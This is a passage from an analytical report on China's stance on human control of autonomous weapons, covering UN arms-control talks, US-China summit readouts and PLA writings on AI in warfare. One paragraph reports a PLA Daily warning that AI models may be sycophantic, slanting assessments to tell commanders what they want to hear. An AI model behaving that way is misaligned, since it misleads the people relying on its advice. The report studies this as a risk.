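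China's delegate hinted at its position in March 2026 by asking whether setting target parameters counts as human intervention. Australia also gives weight to parameters, but as one way of controlling a weapon that remains subject to the rules. If setting parameters does count as human intervention, the Chinese delegate's argument would remove the weapon from the rules altogether.

Other governments besides China wanted a narrower definition. In May 2025 the draft covered weapons that "select and engage" targets. Israel, South Korea and Singapore asked the chair to put back the word "identify", and the United States argued that the GGE had already agreed on it in 2019. The United States wanted to exclude simple contact mines, which explode without identifying anything. Austria replied that the change would exclude much more than mines. By its count, only one of the five loitering munitions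 given as examples in the chair's background paper would still qualify as an autonomous weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross warned that people usually set the target profile in advance, so if "identify" meant setting the profile, the definition would miss most of the weapons that worry governments.

By March 2026 the United States and its allies had gotten "identify" back into the draft, and China benefits from the change as much as they do. On the scope of a future treaty, China has behaved much like other states with advanced weapons industries, which supports the ordinary drafting explanation. China's five-part test remains narrower than anything the others have proposed, but delegates did not spend these meetings arguing about it.

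### The September 2026 session

The GGE finished its text on September 5, 2026. Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) that nearly 130 countries had agreed on a definition, as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

Three weeks later the Washington Post described how the last day had gone, based on documents and three people with knowledge of the talks. China's state news agency Xinhua relayed the story in a report by Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*. The delegates met behind closed doors, with the UN's cameras off and civil society observers out of the room. The United States and Russia had each brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as other delegations had, and the edits came too fast for smaller delegations to follow. American and Russian diplomats had several safeguards deleted:

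- a requirement that the weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way;
- consideration of ethics when armed forces use AI weapons;
- human review of the military targets that an AI system has identified, before a strike.

The last of these would have come closest to answering the questions China leaves open. It specified that a person must review the target before the strike, but not who that person must be. The Washington Post noted that the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, then under revision, contained similar provisions.

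Tan's report does not mention China supporting or opposing the deletions. The GGE decides by consensus, so China did not block the final text. Austria and the other governments that wanted much stronger rules also accepted it. Any of them could have refused the deletions, but that would have meant blocking the whole text, which had taken three years to write.

China had reasons to defend some of the safeguards. Its 2022 paper listed reliability among the qualities of an acceptable weapon, and China has called for ethical standards for military AI since 2021. Xinhua had every reason to mention any Chinese effort to defend either one in its story about American and Russian obstruction, but it mentioned none. Because the story summarised an American newspaper, the omission is only slight evidence that China made no such effort. China had less reason to defend human review of targets, since none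 of its main papers asks that a person look at each target before an attack.

China's silence while two other states removed strict limits from the text may have been deliberate hedging, a way to avoid both the limits and the blame for removing them. Or the delegation may have had no instructions on the deleted clauses, or decided that a non-binding text was not worth contesting. The accounts of the session don't show which explanation is right, though a record of what each delegation said in the closed room might.

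### The Review Conference of November 2026

The September text was meant to lead to a decision on what came next. In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a new protocol to the CCW during 2027. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that they wanted 25 days of negotiations, building on the elements agreed in September. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

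The Review Conference met from November 16 and ran into the early hours of Saturday, November 21. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traces how the mandate shrank:

| Time | Wording on the table |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
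| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | "An instrument containing binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate" in place of "negotiate", with no mention of prohibitions or restrictions |

The parties have two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", and have not decided whether it will be binding. Russia reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies gave a similar picture. *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, says that about 100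 states supported binding rules and names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News said that activists blamed Russia and the United States.

China does not appear in any of these three accounts, but the Guardian reported that it was willing to see a new protocol. The closest statement in China's own words is older and more guarded. In October 2025 China told the First Committee that it "supports the negotiation of an international legally binding instrument when the conditions are mature". A binding instrument under the CCW would normally be a protocol, so the Guardian's report is consistent with that position, though "willing" alone does not convey the condition. Being willing to see a protocol is also weaker than proposing or sponsoring one, and China was not one of the seven states that formally asked for negotiations.

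The conference also did not test how willing China was to accept the stronger mandate, because once Russia had refused the word "negotiate", no other state had to decide. China may have been ready to accept a protocol, or it may have expected all along that another state would block one.

### "When the conditions are mature"

China's support for a treaty therefore depends on the meaning of this clause, which also appears in English as "when conditions are ripe". The Chinese Foreign Ministry's October 2025 statement does not list the conditions or specify who would decide that they had been met. At least three readings are plausible.

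**An agreed definition** is the reading of "conditions" that best fits China's history, since in 2016 China wanted negotiators to define autonomous weapons before settling anything else. On this reading, conditions matured considerably in September 2026.

Mature conditions could mean agreement among the major military powers. China has little reason to accept limits that the United States rejects. On this reading, conditions were further from mature in November 2026 than two years earlier, because the United States had become more hostile to any UN rules on military AI.

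If governments waited to learn what autonomous weapons can do before regulating them, armed forces would already own the weapons by then. China's own model for regulating them, the blinding lasers protocol, was a pre-emptive ban.

For most of the decade, China's support for a treaty weakened as a definition took shape, which suggests that the lack of a definition was not its main objection. In December 2016, before the GGE had held a formal meeting, China supported a binding protocol on use. In April 2018, still without a definition, it said it wished to negotiate a ban. By September 2025 the GGE had a detailed draft, and 42 states jointly declared that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of it. A month later China was still waiting for conditions to mature, and in November it abstained.

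China's record in 2026 is a little more favourable. It joined the consensus on a definition in September and did not vote against negotiations in October, and the Guardian described it as open to a protocol in November. This may reflect a real change in its position, or China may have done the same anyway, since in each case it only had to refrain from objecting. In March its delegate had tried to have a clause of the definition deleted, so China was at least taking seriously the possibility that the definition might one day bind it.

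The clause can be read less generously alongside China's choice of forum. China calls the CCW "the most appropriate forum" for these weapons, and the CCW cannot open negotiations if one party objects, so talks there would begin only after the United States and Russia had consented. Until then, China can support a treaty in principle without the PLA giving up any weapons. Most of the 100 or so states that want binding rules have also kept working in the CCW, so China's preference for it is not suspicious in itself. Some campaigners now want to move the subject to a process without a veto, as governments did with landmines and cluster munitions. China has not joined either of those treaties. If a group of states opened such negotiations on autonomous weapons, China could not rely on a Russian or American objection to block them, and would have to decide whether to attend.

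## What China and the United States have said together

China made its most precise statement about human control at a meeting with the United States rather than in the UN talks. On November 16, 2024, Xi Jinping and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and both governments said afterwards that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later, an American official described a much broader agreement on military AI between Xi and President Donald Trump, but China's account of their meeting does not mention it.

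Most of the evidence comes from readouts, the summaries that governments publish after a meeting. Neither side needs the other's approval for its readout, so each tends to report its leader's remarks at length and skip what it finds awkward. If the same sentence appears in both, the two governments almost certainly accept the wording, though they may understand it differently. A sentence that appears in only one is harder to interpret, because the other government may have rejected it, thought it unimportant, or not published it yet.

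### The nuclear statement of 2024

The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) uses the same words, except that the two presidents "stressed" the need, so diplomats had probably agreed on the wording beforehand. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), a reporter suggested this to Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. Sullivan did not deny it, and called the statement the first of its kind by the two countries.

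The Chinese-language readout is slightly less clear. Its wording, 应维持由人类控制核武器使用的决定, can mean either that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons or that the two countries should uphold a decision to have humans control the weapons' use. The two readings differ little in practice, and China's English version adopts the first.

China's usual formula covers "relevant weapon systems", which could include anything from a ship's gun to a drone swarm, while the nuclear statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Governments hardly ever face that decision, very few people have the authority to make it, and it comes before any weapon is launched. The statement therefore establishes what humans must control and largely establishes when. Each country's chain of command determines which human decides, and in the United States only the president can order nuclear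 use. A breach is also easy to define, because a government that let software order a launch would be violating the statement.

The statement leaves open how much control is enough. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles and a leader has ten minutes to respond. If he trusts the report and orders a launch, a human has still made the decision. The two governments promised nothing about the sensors and software that inform him. The General Assembly tried to cover those in its 2025 resolution on nuclear command.

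The promise also required little of either country. Sullivan saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI, and presented the statement as a basic principle on which the two countries could build. Each leader has his own reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons to himself.

Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul summit's blueprint on military AI, which included a similar nuclear clause. Since China accepted the idea in Lima, that clause was probably not why it declined. Sullivan would not explain the change when a reporter asked.

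The American readout contained a second sentence, in which the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese foreign ministry's first readout, time-stamped 8:28 a.m. on November 17, omitted this point. The ministry added it at 12:04 p.m. in a second text, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). Before then, anyone comparing the two readouts could have concluded that China had refused it. The words "prudent and responsible" also appear in the ministry's summary of Xi's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, so the Americans had apparently accepted a Chinese phrase.

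Sullivan had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would carry the nuclear statement forward. China did not repeat it in its list of results from the September 2026 Washington summit or in its account of the Shenzhen meeting that November. Neither government appears to have withdrawn it.

### Three meetings in 2026

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Their governments published different things about AI each time.

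| Meeting | China's account | American account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | "Constructive exchanges" on AI and an agreement to hold government talks | No mention of AI in the White House fact sheet |
| Washington, September 23–25 | An AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a channel for AI incidents | A channel for AI incidents, and agreement on the term "super intelligence" |
| Shenzhen, November 19 | Xi called for keeping AI under human control | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reported an agreement on human involvement in military decisions |

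After the Beijing summit, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covered aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. The Chinese account was more complete this time, because the foreign ministry's spokesman announced the planned AI talks on May 19, according to the Chinese government website gov.cn. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) called them the first AI talks between the two countries under Trump. The talks took place shortly before Xi flew to Washington. According to China's state radio, officials held them under the trade consultation mechanism, which may be why a treasury secretary speaks for the United States on AI.

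### The AI safety channel

At the Washington summit, the two governments agreed to set up a way to contact each other about AI incidents, and both announced the agreement. The White House called it a "communication channel", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). China's term (沟通渠道), in the list of results that China Central Television published, means the same. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, found that the one-page Chinese statement gave few details.

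Neither announcement, as reported, defined an AI incident. The term could cover a cyberattack that AI agents carry out without orders, the theft of a model, or an armed drone firing by mistake. China's list suggests that military accidents fall outside the AI channel. The channel is one of eight numbered points, while the two armed forces' agreement to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible appears in a separate sentence after them. Officers from both sides discussed crisis communication in Washington on November 2 and 3. *2026年11月中旬国防部例行新闻发布* (2026), from China's Ministry of National Defense, does not mention AI in its summary of their meeting.

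A channel of this kind could still help prevent retaliation after an accident with an autonomous weapon. If a Chinese drone fired on an American ship because of a software fault, for example, China could quickly tell the United States that nobody had ordered the attack. But the channel does not oblige either country to have a person in charge of its drones before they fire.

The summit also produced a small dispute about vocabulary. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Asked about the American usage on September 26, the Chinese foreign ministry's spokesman replied that China attached importance to the American position and "respects" the wording (尊重美方的提法), Xinhua reported. His reply acknowledged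 the American preference without confirming an agreement or adopting the term. Xinhua's Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting two months later has Trump talking about "super intelligence" (超级智能) and Xi about "artificial intelligence" (人工智能).

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi wanted the two countries to communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control".

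The next day Bessent told the television channel CNBC about something more specific. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him putting it in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", SI being super intelligence;
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
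- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

Xinhua mentions neither military AI nor an agreement about it. Its Chinese readout is longer than the English one and separates each leader's remarks from what both sides agreed. The sentence on human control is among Xi's remarks. The joint section reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship, and it does not mention AI. The PLA's news site ran the same text.

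There are good reasons to think Bessent was describing a real agreement. He counted it among the main achievements of the trip, and Xi's published sentence contains nothing like Bessent's distinction between major military actions and others. The idea is also close to China's public position. In September, its UN ambassador had told the Security Council that humans must always hold the final decision-making power. As the Lima and Beijing meetings showed, an omission from one readout is weak evidence that there was no agreement.

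But China had an obvious reason to publish such an agreement if Xi had made one. It has asked other countries for years to keep weapons under human control, and an American president had apparently accepted much of that idea. After Lima, China published the nuclear sentence at once and the sentence on military AI within hours. Bessent's public plans for Shenzhen had not included military AI either. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026) reports that he hoped the two countries would set up a channel to notify each other of risks and would exchange standards for testing AI models. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) described the leaders' approaches in Shenzhen as contrasting and reported Trump's warning that regulation could hamper innovation. That contrast is only weak evidence against Bessent's account, because a president can oppose regulation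 and still want humans in charge of his armed forces.

Most likely, the leaders did discuss military AI, Xi favoured human control in general terms, and the Americans reported a more specific version than China was ready to publish. Alternatively, Bessent may have reported exactly what Xi accepted, and Beijing chose to keep it quiet. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted on November 28 that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. No joint text or Chinese confirmation seems to have appeared, although a spokesman could have confirmed the agreement at a briefing without attracting much attention abroad.

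### "Involved" and "under control"

Even if Xi agreed to every word that Bessent used, China would not have promised much. "Involved" is about the weakest word available, since even the engineer who wrote a weapon's target profile is involved in its strikes. The usual American phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is stronger, because it requires someone to assess the attack. Bessent's first version also oddly has SI making the decisions, so a human could be "involved" merely by receiving a report of them.

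Xi used a stronger word, but he was talking about AI in general. He mentioned human control right after safety risks, so he may have been thinking mainly of AI systems that their users can no longer control, rather than weapons that work as intended.

The two accounts do not show that both leaders want humans to control military AI. The word "control" comes from Xi and "military" from Bessent, and neither account combines the two.

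### What counts as "major"

Bessent's three versions also differ in scope. The first covers any military decision, while the other two cover only major actions or operations. He was speaking in a television interview, so it would be unfair to read his remarks as legal drafting, but they are the only public wording of the agreement. Most of the agreement's effect would depend on whether it is limited to "major" actions or operations.

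| Decision | If "any military decisions" need a human | If only "major" ones do |
|---|---|---|
| A government starts an air campaign | Covered | Covered |
| A drone in that campaign picks out a tank and attacks it | Covered | Probably not covered, since a human launched the campaign |
| A warship's gun shoots down an incoming missile | Covered, though switching the gun on may be involvement enough | Not covered |
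| Software ranks targets for officers to approve | Covered, if a ranking is a decision | Not covered |
| A patrol drone fires on a foreign coastguard ship in peacetime | Covered | Unclear: one small strike, but it could start a war |
| AI agents shut down a rival's power grid | Covered, if armed forces run them | Unclear: serious harm without a shot |

The patrol drone is the most worrying case. Nobody can tell how major an action is until the other side has responded, and the drone would have to fire before then. A rule that depends on how major an action is will therefore be weakest for the small clashes at sea that could draw the two countries into a war neither planned.

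The word "launched", in Bessent's third version, narrows the promise again. People already start wars and campaigns, and no government has proposed leaving that to software. If one human order at the beginning is enough, every later attack could be autonomous. The promise would then require no concession, like the nuclear statement. But it would lack that statement's clarity, because nobody has defined a major operation, while everyone knows when a government has used a nuclear weapon.

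### How either side could check

Neither account mentions a way to verify the agreement, and finding one would be hard. Satellite images can show launchers and ships, but not whether an operator approved a strike. Inspections would be little better, since a crew could switch a weapon to another mode after the inspectors left. Records of who approved what would be better evidence, but they would reveal how each force fights, and whoever holds them could alter them.

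The nuclear statement is no easier to check than a similar promise about drones or missile defences would be, since neither country would let the other inspect its launch procedures. It is more believable because neither leader gains anything by breaking it. Both countries would have more reason to break a promise about those weapons, so it would need more checking. A force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not, and jamming can cut the operator off altogether.

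The two countries could take more modest steps than inspection. Each could tell the other which of its weapons may fire without approval, and under what conditions. The United States already publishes its directive on autonomous weapons, and China could publish an equivalent. After a clash, officers could ask through their crisis channel whether a person had ordered the attack. They could not prove the answer, but if a government were caught lying, others would be less likely to believe its next denial.

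Washington may be content with a loose understanding, since its diplomats spent the same week in Geneva resisting a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, and their officials have an action plan to write. A sentence on military AI in both governments' accounts would be better evidence than anything published about Shenzhen. It would be most useful if, like the Lima statement, it named a specific decision, such as whether to fire on a ship or aircraft with people aboard.

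## What Chinese officers and scholars write about the human role

PLA officers discuss the human role in war in more detail than China's leaders and diplomats do. They write about "intelligentized" warfare (智能化战争), the PLA's term for war shaped by AI. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), of the research organisation RAND, describe it as a top priority of Xi Jinping.

PLA authors disagree about what people will still do in a war fought with AI. Some expect people to set the aims and rules while machines carry them out. Others think fighting will become so fast that people can only supervise. Many insist that a commander must keep the final decision, because AI is unreliable or because nobody can hold a machine responsible. Some hold more than one of these views, occasionally in the same article.

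### How far to trust the PLA's newspaper

Most of the evidence comes from PLA Daily, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission. Lim points out that nothing appears there without institutional approval. But its editors approve articles that contradict each other, so a single article shows only that its argument is permissible. A view that the newspaper has repeated for years is better evidence of the PLA's public position, but it does not establish what officers privately believe or what orders units have.

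A researcher could find a quotation in PLA Daily to support almost any view, so each study's method of choosing texts matters. Takagi's *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) avoids this problem by covering a whole year of articles on military theory.

| Study | Texts | How the researchers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Takagi | About 370 PLA Daily articles from 2023, of which 132 deal with military AI | Every article on military theory that year |
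| Lim | More than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026, narrowed to about 57,000 | Keyword searches of the full text for AI, command or Party control |
| Wang and colleagues | More than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 | Articles from 16 journals and newspapers linked to the PLA, plus senior officers' statements |
| CSET | 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 | Articles by defence experts on obstacles to military AI |

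Takagi's method makes it hardest to pick convenient quotations, but it covers only one year. Lim's count covers more than eight years, but a keyword search shows how often writers use a phrase, not what they mean by it. Of the 2,513 articles that mentioned AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems in 2025, about 6 percent gave human commanders the final decision, up from 5 percent in 2018. Most of the other articles probably had no reason to raise the subject.

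### Humans plan, machines execute

At the end of 2024, an article in PLA Daily recommended a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". According to the Indian news outlet DT Next, commanders would develop the strategy and tactics, AI would carry them out, and people would keep some oversight.

The division of labour in the article's model is less clear than it sounds, because plans can vary widely in detail. A commander can order drones to destroy the air defences in a valley and let them choose the targets, or can choose each radar and the minute of each strike, so that the drones only fly to the targets.

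A contributor to PLA Daily (2023) described how crews might direct drones that accompany their aircraft. The crew gives a drone a task that specifies the starting conditions, the desired result and the limits the drone must respect. The drone then keeps formation, avoids threats and carries out the task "relatively autonomously" (相对自主地). The contributor considered the low autonomy of current drones a weakness. The crew would have control because they set the task and its limits, but they might never see the target.

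Software may also help to write the plan. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida (2022) found that PLA writers expected "human-machine collaborative decision making" to become normal, with AI and officers making up for each other's weaknesses. Some of the writers Takagi cites wanted language models to turn a commander's guidance into reconnaissance plans, firing plans and eventually whole operational plans. The human's role in planning would then be to give general instructions and approve a draft.

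### The pressure of speed

A contributor to PLA Daily (2021) estimated how quickly armed forces had gone from observing the enemy to acting in recent wars:

| War | Time from observation to action |
|---|---|
| Gulf War, 1991 | About 3 days |
| Kosovo, 1999 | About 3 hours |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | 19 minutes |
| Iraq, 2003 | 10 minutes |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | Almost none, for drones that both find and strike targets |

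The author concluded that decisions based only on a commander's experience now looked "dull and slow" (愚钝迟缓). The change is real for targets that soon move or hide, but the comparison exaggerates it, because finding and hitting one vehicle with a drone is a much smaller job than planning a coalition air campaign. Planned American air strikes still take days to prepare.

Takagi found PLA authors who expected AI to take over command decisions in three phases. First it would improve human decisions, for example by telling a commander about similar past wars. Then it would help throughout operational planning. Eventually it would run the whole process from planning to combat and dominate decisions on the battlefield. Some authors thought this last phase likely because AI had outscored more than 90 percent of candidates in the American bar exam and might similarly surpass most commanders. This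 argument was weak because exam candidates do not face an enemy trying to deceive them. Other authors in the same newspaper made a similar point about deception in war.

The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association, a non-governmental body, tried to combine speed with human authority in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019). The paper predicts that hypersonic weapons and drone swarms will bring "flash wars", in which autonomous fighting between machines "might be the only way out". But it also calls human soldiers the ultimate decision makers about when to enter and leave "the chain of operations", and says the biggest challenge is making sure that people can take over at any time.

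The human in this account starts the machines and may interrupt them, but doesn't approve each strike. In a fight that lasts seconds, the human may have little chance to interrupt them. According to Lim, PLA Daily has described a similar arrangement, in which commanders delegate limited autonomy, with people in, on or out of the loop, but keep the authority to intervene.

Liu, in *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, reports that a PLA Daily commentary from April 2026 cited the American and Israeli campaign against Iran in urging the PLA to adopt AI faster. The commentary described the campaign as the first to use AI in every stage of operations, from intelligence to assessing the results.

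### Why commanders should keep the decision

The article that recommended "humans plan and AI executes" also called for commanders to make the final decisions, partly because AI is a "black box" whose reasoning people cannot inspect. It also warned that AI lacks self-awareness, according to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps?* (2025).

The Chinese writers Takagi cites listed more practical weaknesses. AI systems learn from large amounts of labelled data, but most of the data an army collects in war is unlabelled, and the enemy mixes in false information. AI also does not understand the law of war, so it might kill civilians indiscriminately, and some of the writers wanted a human in the loop for that reason. They were writing in 2023, and their complaints about language models were about the ChatGPT of that time. Concern about data has grown since then, though. Lim counted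 nine articles in 2018 that linked AI to the quality or management of its data, and 77 in 2025.

In June 2026 a PLA Daily author raised the problem of AI sycophancy, which human approval may not solve. Liu explains in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* that sycophancy is the tendency of AI models to produce answers users want to hear. If a commander already favours an attack, the software may distort its assessment to support him and leave out the alternatives. He still makes the final decision, but he relies on advice that largely repeats his own opinion.

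Rong and Hu both work at the PLA's National Defense University, and Hu, who held the rank of major general, designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI* (2025), they asked whether an army could let artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI on a par with human intelligence, decide when to fire. They argued that an army's weapons would deter an enemy much less if it kept that decision from AGI, but that handing it over would give machines the power of life and death.

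Rong and Hu left that question open but concluded that AI "must remain subject to human control". One of their reasons was that people might misuse the technology in moments of passion or impulse. Control in this sense has to restrain the commander as well as the machine, so it cannot simply mean giving the commander the final say.

Arguments for human control that rest on AI's unreliability become weaker as AI improves. Some writers Takagi cites accepted this, and expected humans to remain supreme only until the "technological singularity", the hypothetical point when AI surpasses human intelligence. Lim found an argument in PLA Daily that better software would not weaken: only a human commander can bear the risk and responsibility of war. But a commander can be responsible for a weapon he launched hours ago, so this argument requires only an accountable officer, not someone watching the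 strike.

### People, not weapons, decide wars

PLA authors who insist on the importance of people are also repeating one of Mao Zedong's best-known ideas. In his 1938 lectures on the war against Japan, Mao said that weapons are important but people are decisive. China's forces were then much worse equipped than Japan's. Mao argued in his theory of "people's war" that a weaker army could win a long war if it mobilised the population.

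The idea is still orthodox. Another contributor to PLA Daily (2023) wrote that the main factor deciding victory is people, not things (决定战争胜负的主要因素是人而不是物), and that the army must rely on and mobilise the masses.

"Decide" (决定) here means to determine the outcome. Mao was explaining why armies win, not who should authorise an attack. In his sense, a farmer who hides soldiers helps decide a war, and so does an engineer who designs a better drone. A swarm that picked its own targets would be compatible with this doctrine, as long as the skill and determination of the people behind it won the war.

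Some of the PLA authors Takagi discusses write that humans will always be the decisive factor in war, but they may not be asking for a person to approve each strike. The doctrine could still give officers a politically safe way to argue against relying too much on machines, because it comes from Mao and nobody in the PLA can easily object to him.

### The Party commands the gun

Mao said in 1938 that the Party commands the gun and that the gun must never command the Party. Xi leads both the Party and its Central Military Commission, and the PLA's first duty is to obey the Party. If control means this kind of obedience, the main danger is that a machine or an officer will disobey.

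If an operator refused to fire because she doubted that a target was lawful, Western campaigners would see her refusal as the best possible evidence of human judgment, but a leadership that worries mainly about obedience might see it as a loss of control.

Party command could therefore lead China towards autonomous weapons or away from them. A machine has no political ambitions, so leaders who distrust their officers may find it attractive. By January 2026, five of the six members Xi had appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 were gone. Lim cites Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, who argue that China's leaders may use AI decision-support systems to compensate for a "weak and inexperienced" officer corps. But a weapon that has lost contact with headquarters cannot receive new orders, and one that learns may carry out its old orders in unexpected ways.

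Lim found almost no support in PLA Daily for replacing commanders with AI. That may reflect professional conviction, but officers also have an interest in defending their own authority. The PLA also has to decide how much autonomy to give its human commanders. Tang, in *Emphasis on Battlefield Execution Supports 2027 Goal*, finds signs in recent PLA Daily articles that senior officers worry about balancing front-line commanders' autonomy with political control.

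The phrase "human control" can therefore refer to different people and different dangers:

| Idea of control | Who the human is | What a loss of control looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Operator at the trigger | The person who fires the weapon or can stop it | The weapon attacks something she would have spared |
| Commander's responsibility | The officer who ordered the mission | Nobody answers for the attack |
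| People's war | The population and its soldiers | The army trusts technology and neglects its people |
| Party command | The leadership, acting through the chain of command | A weapon or an officer acts against orders |

If a drone chooses its own target within limits that headquarters set, and hits the kind of target its commander wanted, humans have kept control in the last three senses. Only someone who expects the operator to choose or check the target would object.

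### Chinese scholarship on ethics

Metcalf found no published PLA policy on AI ethics in 2022, so it is hard to know whether the PLA has internal rules for ethics reviews. Civilian scholars and retired officers write more openly, but they have no authority over weapons.

The arms control association's 2019 paper mostly asks questions about whether a commander should have to activate a machine because it reacts faster than a person, how anyone can guarantee human judgment and control, and whether the manufacturer or the user should answer for damage an AI weapon causes. It also cites Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who considered unified ethical guidelines unnecessary and hard to implement across cultures. Zeng wanted countries to coordinate their standards. China's 2021 position paper similarly allows for "national or regional ethical norms".

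Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua University, proposed different rules for different tasks in a response to Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. Nuclear command and the identification of targets in lethal operations would need a human in or on the loop, while some reconnaissance and logistics systems could gradually come to operate without one.

Sun also warned that in many systems the human role is "often reduced to formal approval or symbolic oversight", and argued that armed forces must be able to show that their control is real. Sun's position is closer to "meaningful human control" than anything in China's main position papers. But Sun would still let a supervised machine identify people to attack, as long as someone could intervene.

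Qi Haotian, of Peking University, doubts that keeping the final decision under human control is enough. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), Qi observes that armed forces embed AI at many points in the systems that inform the person making that decision, rather than simply replacing that person. The nuclear statement of 2024 does not cover these uses. In the same collection, Sun suggests extending the nuclear principle to other strategic weapons with a strong deterrent effect, though experts would first have to define them.

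### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

Sun and Qi take part in an unofficial, or "Track II", dialogue on AI and national security, in which American and Chinese experts meet but do not negotiate for their governments. The Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) started the dialogue in October 2019 and had held 14 rounds by June 2026.

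The Chinese and American experts found early on that they needed to compare vocabulary. According to Tsinghua CISS's interim report on the dialogue (2024), the Chinese side proposed 64 terms and the American side 42, and they reached a joint interpretation of 25. In August 2024 each side published its own glossary for readers to compare, rather than trying to write shared definitions. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily, "It's about understanding why we define things differently."

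The comparison below draws on Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) and Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which the American experts have since expanded.

| Term | Chinese experts | American experts |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Humans confirm at critical points, such as verifying the target and before the strike | Operators make informed, conscious decisions, know enough to judge legality, and have training and a tested weapon |
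| Controllability | Human judgment from research to use, so that people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate the system | The ability to understand, regulate and manage the system's decisions and output |
| Decision point | A commander's decision about the troops, after receiving orders and understanding the superior's intentions | A point in space and time when a commander or staff expects to make a key decision |
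| Checking a target | An AI system confirms that the target is legitimate | Validation covers the law of war and the rules of engagement; the entry does not specify who does it |

The Chinese experts, who included two professors at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired senior colonels, noted that "meaningful human control" is "not an official military term". This helps explain why the phrase is missing from China's main position papers.

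The Chinese experts' explanation of the phrase is surprisingly strict. A person would have to confirm a strike just before it happens, which the American definition does not explicitly require. This would rule out a loitering munition that selects and attacks a tank without human confirmation. But other entries in the Chinese glossary describe an AI system that confirms by itself that a target is lawful, then receives authority to act within a defined scope under human supervision. The experts apparently understood what campaigners wanted but did not assume that every weapon would work that way.

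They also included "human judgment" in their definition of control, although China's diplomats had rejected that phrase as vague in 2016. Chinese and American specialists can use both words without much difficulty when they aren't drafting rules, so the dispute in Geneva over "judgment" and "control" may be partly about whose vocabulary the treaty talks adopt.

The dialogue has also produced some agreement on substance. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (April 2024) records the experts' common understanding that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi endorsed nearly the same principle seven months later. The experts may have helped bring that about, though the principle is so basic that the two governments could easily have reached it without them. The experts also agreed that AI weapons should operate under "appropriate human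 oversight or control", which leaves each side to decide what is appropriate.

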